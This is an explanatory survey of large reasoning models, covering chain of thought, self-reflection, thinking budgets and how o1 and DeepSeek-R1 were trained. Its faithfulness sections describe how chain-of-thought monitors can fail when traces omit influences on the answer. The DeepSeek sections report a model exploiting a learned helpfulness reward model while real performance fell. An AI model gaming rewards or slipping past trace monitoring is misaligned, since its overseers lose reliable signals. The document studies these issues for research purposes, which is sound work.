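# Chain of thought, self-reflection and thinking budgets in large reasoning models

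## What a reasoning model does before it answers

A large reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and let users read the reasoning in full. A model of this kind may respond to a hard school mathematics problem with thousands of words of algebra, expressions of doubt and repeated checks before it gives a solution of a few lines.

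Researchers usually credit the performance of these models to writing out intermediate steps (chain of thought), checking and revising those steps (self-reflection), and matching the length of the working to the problem (budget allocation). Sceptics doubt that the written steps show how the model reached its answer, and that the models' skill extends far beyond the kinds of problem used in training.

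### Tokens, layers and training

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a digit. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the notation of Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, the probability of a whole response y to a question x is the product of these single predictions:

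p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Most current models compute each prediction with a transformer, a network of stacked layers. Each layer lets every position in the text draw on earlier positions, transforms the result and passes it to the next layer. The number of layers is fixed, so the model puts the same depth of calculation into the next token whether that token is a comma or the first digit of a long product. The model can calculate in more depth only by writing more tokens, because each token it writes becomes input to its next run. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering rather than training. A thinking budget is the number of tokens a model may use, or does use, before it answers.

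Training starts with predicting the next token across a huge body of text, which produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on chosen examples, which the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a problem (rollouts), each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Where a program can check the final answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correct answers automatically, without anyone writing a worked solution. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

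### From scratchpads to trained reasoning

The idea of having a model write out intermediate steps to get around its fixed number of layers is older than o1. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to add using the school method, with the working written in a space they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the training text records that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, before it gives the answer, 86. The models trained on numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could add numbers of this length, and on unseen sums of nine and ten digits they improved steadily with size. Models without a scratchpad failed at every size tested, up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

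The models were still unreliable when they wrote out their steps. Doing so raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%, which left about half its answers wrong. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scratchpad as a working memory and notes that nothing in it ensures that each state follows validly from the last.

Soon afterwards, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without training. They put eight worked examples before the question, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest models. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did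 worse than when they answered directly.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then removed the examples from the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on another arithmetic set. The phrase did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

These prompts drew out step-by-step working that the models could already produce, and reasoning models produce it without being asked. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that an ordinary model with a chain of thought tends to follow one approach to its end, while R1 tries several, goes back over them and sometimes abandons one.

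### A worked example

The following trace is invented and far shorter than a real one. The problem is to find the area of a rectangle that is 3 cm longer than it is wide and has a perimeter of 26 cm.

| Line | Invented trace | What the line does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The width is w, so the length is w + 3. The perimeter is 26. | Sets up the problem |
| 2 | So w + (w + 3) = 26, which gives w = 11.5. | Takes a step, wrongly |
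| 3 | Let me check. Sides of 11.5 and 14.5 give a perimeter of 52, not 26. | Checks itself |
| 4 | Wait, I counted only one width and one length. | Abandons line 2 |
| 5 | Two of each make 26, so w + (w + 3) = 13 and w = 5. | Takes a step |
| 6 | The length is 8, and the area is 5 × 8 = 40. | Takes a step |
| 7 | Check: 2 × (5 + 8) = 26. That works. | Checks itself |
| 8 | I'm confident in 40. | Decides to stop |

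After line 8, the model writes a marker that closes the working, and then the answer, 40 square centimetres. The text between the question and that marker is the reasoning trace.

The model produced every line by the same next-token prediction, with no separate program to check line 2 and no timer to stop it at line 8. Training made "Let me check" a likely continuation, and the closing marker is also a token with a probability. Had that probability been low after line 7, the model would have gone on checking. In models of the o1 type, chain of thought, self-reflection and budget allocation are usually patterns in one stream of tokens rather than separate modules. The evidence for this comes mainly from R1 and other open models, since OpenAI has published neither o1's raw traces nor its training recipe. Some products also control length from outside, as with the adjustable thinking of Claude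 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3. Both appear in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025).

Real traces can have much the same shape. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter model from the R1 family on ten hard mathematics problems, where its traces averaged 144 sentences. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20. It then converts the number to decimal, gets 419,430, and finds that this needs only 19 bits. Because the two answers differ, it rechecks its arithmetic and eventually explains that the leading zero does not count.

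Reasoning models often recheck an answer without improving it. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination and give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 must add 2 bolts of blue fibre to "half that much" white. The model reaches 3 almost at once, then repeatedly rereads the phrase and gets 3 each time.

Counts of self-reflection also depend on how each paper labels sentences. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) labels "But let me double-check" as planning because it starts a verification. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) separates verification from backtracking, whereas Bogdan and colleagues group backtracking with expressions of confusion. All these labels describe a sentence's wording, and experiments are needed to determine whether the sentence changed anything.

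### What "faithful" can mean

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. Researchers have used the word for several things, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data. It helps to ask separately whether the answer depends on the trace, whether the trace mentions what influenced the answer, and whether a reader can learn from the trace what the model is doing.

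Dependence has a simple mathematical form. Wu and colleagues write the probability of an answer as a sum over all the traces r that the model might produce:

p(answer | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(answer | r, x)

If the last factor barely changes from one trace to another, the trace has little effect on the answer. Suppose someone cuts the invented trace after line 2 and forces the model to answer. A model that relies on its written working should multiply 11.5 by 14.5 and give 166.75. If it still gives 40, it reached that answer some other way.

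Wei and colleagues ran early tests of whether the reasoning steps matter. When they had the model write a row of dots instead of the steps, or give its reasoning after the answer, it was about as accurate as when it answered directly. For those models and problems, both the content of the steps and their place before the answer mattered. Later researchers have cut reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes in them and paraphrased them.

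An answer can depend on a trace that leaves out something important. Suppose the rectangle question came with a note saying that a professor got 40. The model might adjust its algebra to reach 40, and depend on every line of it, without mentioning the note. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set a stricter standard for what they call mechanistic faithfulness. The network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) must encode the content of a step, and that encoding must help cause the output.

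Monitorability is what a reader can learn from the trace, and it depends on the reader as well as the text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists the ways monitoring can fail: the trace omits the information, presents it in a form that is hard to understand, or states it clearly to a reader who still draws the wrong conclusion. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses three kinds of monitorability test. Some check whether a monitor can spot an outside influence on the response, some look for the steps a task requires, and some require the monitor to predict a property of the final response.

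A study by Li and colleagues shows that these properties can occur separately. Three open models analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded each analysis with access to the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. For the smallest model, the jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. Yet the traces had some connection to what went on inside that model. Suppressing an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random signals changed it in 5 to 11. The difference is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051), so the study is better evidence that a monitor can fail because of its own limitations than that the traces were faithful.

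Their other study had the opposite result. A monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint from an authority had changed, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success gave no evidence about the trace.

### What "general" can mean

Claims that these models have learned to reason in general also combine three separate questions. The first is whether the skill carries over to new subjects. Most problems that a program can grade come from mathematics and programming, and success there does not imply success in law or history. The second is whether the skill holds as problems get harder. Nye and colleagues ran an early test of this with nine- and ten-digit sums, keeping the method the same and increasing only the length. The third is whether the training added anything to the base model.

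Answering that last question requires a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 2%, but its pass@100 is about 87%. If training raises pass@1 to 80% and leaves pass@100 unchanged, it has usefully made the model more reliable at finding a solution it could already reach, but has not taught it a new one. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that base models can already reason and that thinking models learn when to do so.

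Two tests appear constantly in this literature. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong American school students. The Mathematical Association of America runs it and invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on one qualifying paper and the top 5% on another. The exam has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can grade these answers instantly and guesses are rarely correct, but the grade depends only on the final answer, not on the working. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that should not be answerable with a web search alone. Most developers report results on its Diamond subset of 198 questions.

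AIME and GPQA now do little to separate leading models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) leaderboard, now archived, had a top score of 95.45% on September 1, 2026, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its index that month because models had saturated it. On contest mathematics, Epoch AI found, when GPT-5 was new in 2025, that several models scored above 95% at all but the higher difficulty ratings. At the next rating up, which includes a few AIME problems, GPT-5 scored 69% but solved every problem at least once in four attempts. Epoch AI attributed the shortfall to reliability rather than capability, a distinction pass@k is designed to show. AIME and GPQA scores remain useful for comparing the first reasoning models with their predecessors, but they are weak evidence about transfer because both tests stay within mathematics and natural science.

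### Which evidence bears on which question

Developers' reports are the main source on how a company trained a model and what it scored, but they offer little on faithfulness. Proofs about transformers establish which problems require written steps, and therefore when an answer would have to depend on a trace or something like it. Researchers test this dependence directly by editing a trace. They plant hints to test whether the trace mentions an influence, and give traces to a human or a second model to test monitorability. Experiments with thinking budgets measure whether more text brings better answers, though extra text can help without being an accurate account. To study generality, researchers use puzzles whose difficulty they can raise gradually, problems from unfamiliar fields to test transfer, and training experiments that compare a model with its base model to show what the training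 added. Measurements of internal activity can reveal a calculation that the text leaves out. Comparisons across model generations help check whether all these findings still hold, because a result about R1 may not apply to a later model that can solve the same problem without writing anything down.

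## How OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained

OpenAI announced o1 with benchmark scores, two graphs and several sample traces, but didn't describe its training method in enough detail for another company to follow. DeepSeek described its method in a paper when it released R1, and added detail in the peer-reviewed version that *Nature* published in September 2025.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

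OpenAI's main claim in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) is that o1 becomes more accurate with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each problem. Two graphs of AIME accuracy support this claim. Both plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in accuracy required multiplying the computation by about the same factor each time. OpenAI also wrote that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. It published sample traces to illustrate these habits but did not measure how often they occurred or how much they helped.

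On AIME 2024, o1 averaged 74% when it answered each problem once. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a separately trained scoring function raised it to 93%. GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model OpenAI used for comparison, averaged 12% (the appendix to OpenAI's announcement gives 9.3%). Of o1's three scores, only the 74% measures what a single trace achieves, because the other two also depend on software that compares finished attempts.

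The gains over GPT-4o varied by subject. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 92.8% in physics against GPT-4o's 59.5%, but 69.2% in biology against 61.6%. Human raters preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. Training on problems with checkable answers would produce this pattern, though OpenAI did not say which problems it used.

OpenAI hid the raw traces and showed users a model-written summary instead. It gave safety monitoring as a reason, along with user experience and competitive advantage. A developer might one day search the traces for signs that a model is manipulating its user, but this works only if the model can express its thoughts unaltered. OpenAI therefore said it could not train the traces to comply with its policies or please users, and it did not want users to see the unpoliced text that would result. The monitoring argument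 assumes that the traces are "faithful and legible", and the announcement contains no test of that assumption. Users could still see the number of hidden tokens. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) used these counts to study how long o1-preview thought, without access to the text.

OpenAI did not disclose o1's base model, the problems it was trained on, the source of its rewards, the learning algorithm or the amount of computation. In February 2025, OpenAI reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* that it had trained o1 to write and run code as well as to reason in text, and that it had used considerably more computation to train o3, the next model.

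That paper also compares strategies designed by engineers with those a model learned. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI gave o1 extra training on code and built a system that sampled 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points, while 50 random choices would have averaged 156. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with a much simpler rule, submitting the 50 attempts out of 1,024 that had used the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. In some traces, o3 wrote a slow, simple program to check the output of a faster one. OpenAI says such strategies emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone designing them. Since it has not published o3's training data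 either, outsiders cannot check whether the model had examples to copy.

### One training step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to test what happens when reinforcement learning starts directly from a base model, with no worked examples to imitate first. It trained a second model, R1, for users. Both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training in enough detail to follow a single step.

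The software first inserts a question into a fixed template. The template describes an assistant that thinks before it answers and puts its reasoning and answer in separate pairs of tags. DeepSeek left out instructions to reflect or use a particular strategy because it wanted to see what the training would produce without them.

The model then writes 16 rollouts for the question. The rollouts differ because the model samples each token. One training step covers 32 questions, or 512 rollouts.

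Next, a program scores every rollout. In mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a set format, and the program compares it with a reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution on test cases. Rollouts that put the reasoning inside the required tags receive a separate format reward. The questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

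This is a very simple form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek chose fixed rules over a neural network trained to judge quality because a model can learn to exploit such a network's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this happen with a network trained to judge helpfulness, as the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

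The scores then have to become instructions for changing the network. DeepSeek uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same question. If rollout i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts reach the right answer and all 16 use the tags properly. The format reward then adds the same amount to every score and drops out of the calculation. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Other results give other advantages:

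| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

With answer-based rewards, a rare success has a large effect, but the model learns nothing from a question it always fails or always solves. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the *Nature* paper, stressed in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the method needs a starting model that already guesses fairly well. If a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 28% chance of containing a success.

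Finally, training adjusts the network's parameters to increase this quantity, here written for a group of G rollouts:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ { min[ ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − βDᵢ }

ρᵢ = p(oᵢ | q) / p₀(oᵢ | q)

Dᵢ = pᵣ(oᵢ | q) / p(oᵢ | q) − log[ pᵣ(oᵢ | q) / p(oᵢ | q) ] − 1

Here q is the question and oᵢ is a rollout. The rollout's probability is p under the current model, p₀ under the version that generated it, and pᵣ under a reference model. The ratio ρᵢ = p/p₀ starts at 1. Increasing it raises J when the advantage is positive and lowers J when the advantage is negative, so training makes correct rollouts more likely and wrong ones less likely.

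The probability ratio is needed because the model changes while it is still learning from old rollouts. DeepSeek generates 8,192 rollouts at a time and splits them into 16 batches, so by the last batch it has already updated the model 15 times. The clip function limits how much a correct rollout can gain from one set of samples. DeepSeek states its setting, ε = 10, only for R1's first round of reinforcement learning. That clipping was loose, because the gain stops only when the ratio reaches 11, and the lower limit of −9 has no effect on a ratio that can't be negative.

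The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from the reference model and is zero where the two agree. If training has doubled the probability of some text, D is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. DeepSeek multiplied this by β = 0.001, which makes it tiny compared with an advantage of 1.73. It also replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps. Both choices meant that R1-Zero could move far from its base model over thousands of steps.

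GRPO also avoids training the second network that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, normally uses to predict from a partial response how well the attempt will turn out. DeepSeek considers such predictions a poor fit for long traces, since the model may later contradict what it has already written. It adds that PPO's usual KL penalty builds up with each token and may discourage long responses. R1-Zero's traces may therefore have grown longer partly because it was trained with GRPO. Researchers still use this approach, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with the same right-or-wrong rewards.

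### Why useless steps earn reward too

When the reward depends only on the final answer, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same rule. If the invented rectangle trace from the previous section is one of the four correct rollouts, its mistaken line, "w = 11.5", gets an advantage of +1.73, and so does the line that corrects it. A digression, a redundant check or a harmless false statement would also get +1.73.

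Some of this cancels out. If a digression appears in half the correct rollouts and half the wrong ones, two rollouts push it up by 1.73 each and six push it down by 0.58 each, which totals about zero. Over many questions, GRPO tends to favour text that makes a right answer more likely. But the signal is noisy with only 16 rollouts per question, and there is little pressure to remove text that makes no difference.

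*DeepSeekMath* also divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a wrong 10,000-token rollout gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 1,000-token rollout. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* is written for whole rollouts and omits this division, so it is unclear from the formula whether a weaker per-token penalty on long wrong rollouts contributed to R1-Zero's growing traces.

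The reward checks only the answer and the tags, so a sound derivation and a muddled one receive the same reward if both end in the right number. Training therefore favors traces that help the model reach the right answer, whether or not they are faithful, meaning that they accurately describe how the model got there. Kambhampati told Science News that it was strange to train on outcomes alone and then believe that the system had learned something about the process. This is a fair criticism of what the reward measures, but it does not prove that the steps are irrelevant, since a model that depends on its steps can score higher by improving them.

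### What DeepSeek saw during training

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the paper, in January 2025, reported 71.0%.) Taking a majority vote over multiple attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, the model reached high accuracy on the easier levels early, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Its average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

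The traces also changed in style. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the count of ten words chosen by three people as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "verify" and "check", rose 5- to 7-fold during training. However, "but" and "however" are common in writing without any self-checking, and longer responses contain more of these words even if the model uses them at the same rate. DeepSeek describes no adjustment for length. The traces probably did come to contain more reflective language, but the increase is weak evidence that the model checked itself more often per line of working.

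The word "wait" followed its own pattern. It was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

But DeepSeek changed the training at nearly the same time as the surge in "wait". At step 8,200, it doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it attributes a jump in both response length and score to that change. The model may have reached a new stage of learning, or it may already have had the habit and shown it more often once it could write longer responses. DeepSeek did not run a second copy with the old limit, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. Later experiments with other models have varied the token limit directly.

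The best-known observation from the project is a single trace from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The model was trying to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, for a > 1. It squared both sides twice, arrived at an equation in x⁴, and then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the original equation and started squaring again. In the January 2025 version of the paper, DeepSeek presented this as the model learning to rethink its approach, and called it an "aha moment" for the researchers too.

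The printed trace ends before the model reaches an answer, so readers cannot tell whether its second attempt, which begins with the same step as the first, went better. The example shows that reinforcement learning on answers can lead a model to write such a sentence, but one chosen trace cannot show that the sentence helped. Later experiments examined that question. According to Nature's news report, republished by Scientific American as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model after comments from referees.

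### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero mixed languages within a trace, and its output was often hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 separately, in four stages, and tested the model after each one. The table below gives percentage scores on AIME, the hard problems of the programming test LiveCodeBench, IF-Eval and AlpacaEval 2.0. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another model to judge open-ended responses.

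| Model | Training just completed | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, hard | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning from the base model | 77.9 | 17.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | Stage 1: fine-tuning on a few thousand traces | 59.0 | 23.2 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Stage 2: reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 30.4 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | Stage 3: fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 33.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
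| R1 | Stage 4: reinforcement learning on all kinds of request | 79.8 | 34.4 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek first trained the base model to imitate several thousand long traces, a stage it calls the cold start. It sampled these traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and readable text. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. The resulting model was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but scored 19 points lower on AIME.

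The cold start also shaped R1's writing style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek thought users would find first-person reasoning more engaging. The company acknowledges that this may lead people to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1's hesitations may not reveal how it works, since people edited the cold-start examples to sound that way.

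The second stage repeated the training of R1-Zero and recovered most of the lost mathematics performance. DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. To test its effect, DeepSeek trained a smaller 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the traces increasingly mixed languages, so rewarding accuracy alone was not enough to keep them readable. Adding it kept the language consistent and did not hurt mathematics scores, but slightly lowered coding scores.

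For the third stage, DeepSeek had the stage 2 model write many solutions and kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual answers, translation and other general work, then fine-tuned the original base model, rather than the stage 2 model, on the whole collection. The earlier reinforcement learning therefore influenced the final model only through text that the stage 2 model had written.

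The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It improved open-ended responses a great deal but AIME scores only a little. The helpfulness model scored only the final response, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The harmlessness model also scored the reasoning trace. OpenAI said it had to avoid this kind of pressure on the trace to keep it useful for monitoring.

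After all four stages of training, R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, though it doubled R1-Zero's score on hard programming problems. R1 did worse than R1-Zero on some tests, scoring 71.5% against 75.8% on GPQA Diamond and 78.8% against 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. Reinforcement learning from the base model alone could therefore produce most of R1's skill at competition mathematics. DeepSeek puts the cost of both models and the fine-tuning data at $294,000 in rented computing time. The base model had cost another $6 million or so, according to Scientific American.

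### Passing the skill on, and methods that failed

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. In this process, called distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's output. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6%.

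DeepSeek then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without distillation, and it reached 47.0%. For a model of that size, training on R1's traces worked far better than reinforcement learning. The result also lends some support to OpenAI's mention of competitive advantage, since anyone who can collect enough visible traces can train on them.

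The distilled models were not themselves trained with reinforcement learning, and they learned to write "wait" and "let me check" by imitating R1. This matters for interpreting research on reasoning traces because much of it uses these smaller models. Bogdan and colleagues, for example, examined the 14-billion-parameter one.

DeepSeek reported that process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the answer, had not worked for R1. It found that steps are hard to define outside narrow tasks, that automatic labels for a correct step are unreliable and human labels too expensive, and that the model learns to exploit the scorer. *DeepSeekMath*, an earlier paper from the company, had found that rewarding steps worked better than rewarding answers alone in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. For R1, DeepSeek judged the advantage too small to justify the extra computation.

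DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, a technique behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It splits a solution into parts, explores many possible continuations as branches, and uses a value model to decide which branches look promising. Text can continue in far more ways than a Go position can, so DeepSeek limited how far each branch could extend, but the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. Training a value model to judge partial solutions also proved difficult.

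These failures are relevant to how o1 might work. In December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning* proposed that o1 used search to generate good solutions and then learned from them. A month later, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for the December version of o1, with no tree search in its training, so search was not necessary to reach that level. OpenAI may still have used it, and DeepSeek cautions that its own failures do not show that the methods cannot work.

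DeepSeek's early attempts with small base models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, also failed to bring a meaningful gain on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models repeated themselves and made little use of the extra text.

### Longer traces for harder problems

DeepSeek examined how R1 allocates its thinking budget on 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, using fewer than 7,000 on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 of its attempts hardly helped, even though those attempts together used more tokens than one R1 response.

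R1 writes more on harder problems, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes as the model adapting its computation to the problem. This can happen without the model judging a problem's difficulty and setting aside a suitable budget. Harder problems often need more steps, and a model that keeps going until a check succeeds will write more when its first attempts fail. Difficulty here means difficulty for R1, which DeepSeek measured by how often the model solved each problem.

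DeepSeek says R1 tends to use fewer than 100 tokens on a question such as 1 + 1. R1 learned some of this brevity from its cold-start training data, for which DeepSeek had another model write short responses to simple sums. None of the rewards that DeepSeek lists favors using fewer tokens, and the company suggests that explicitly training the model to allocate its token budget would widen the gap in token use between easy and hard problems.

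Longer thinking also did not always correct a trace that had gone wrong. On AIME 2024, R1 solved 79.8% of problems in a single attempt, but 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. DeepSeek acknowledges that some traces get stuck in a mistaken line of reasoning, and that starting over can work better than continuing.

### No control group, and a base model that had read a great deal

DeepSeek ran controlled comparisons on some side questions, such as the language reward and distillation, but not on its main claims about R1-Zero. To test whether self-reflection raised the scores, it could have trained a second copy of the base model the same way while suppressing reflection. The report shows that scores, response length and the use of reflective words rose together during training, but not which of them caused the others to rise. OpenAI's graphs have the same limitation and give less detail about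 what changed between one point and the next.

R1-Zero's training used no supervised data after the base model stage, and DeepSeek often describes the model as having learned without such data. However, DeepSeek-V3-Base had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. DeepSeek also found that some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Before any reinforcement learning, the base model scored 15.6% on AIME 2024, above GPT-4o's 9.3%.

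In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI's researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its base model would have absorbed any AI-written text on the web. It did not publish the training data. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had not copied OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's training method worked well enough without them.

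DeepSeek's best answer to the suspicion of copying from o1 is an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning traces. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, against 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Copying from o1 is therefore not needed to explain large gains of this kind. But Qwen2-Math already specialized in mathematics, and people were publishing worked solutions, complete with checks and second attempts, long before o1. The experiment doesn't show how much of the reasoning was new and how much the reinforcement learning drew out of the model's earlier training data.

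## What proofs show about computing in written steps

Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek explained why writing out tokens should make a model better at reasoning. Theoretical computer scientists have proved part of the answer. They study which problems a transformer with ideal parameters could solve on inputs of any length, and how many more it could solve if it wrote some tokens before answering.

A transformer processes every position of its input in parallel, so one pass can do a lot of arithmetic, but its fixed number of layers allows only a short chain of calculations in which each depends on the one before. Each written token extends the chain by carrying a result from the top layer back to the bottom. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that the number of layers limits this chain when the model answers without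 writing steps, while T written tokens allow about T dependent calculations.

### Composing permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE, and the task is to find their final order after applying each permutation in the input in turn. Each permutation lists the objects' current positions in their new order, so 2 3 1 5 4 turns ABCDE into BCAED.

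| Next permutation | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 3 1 5 4 | BCAED |
| 1 4 2 3 5 | BECAD |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | DBECA |
| 3 2 1 4 5 | EBDCA |

A model that writes down the second column as it goes needs only the latest order and the next permutation at each step. A thousand permutations take a thousand steps, and the last step is no harder than the first.

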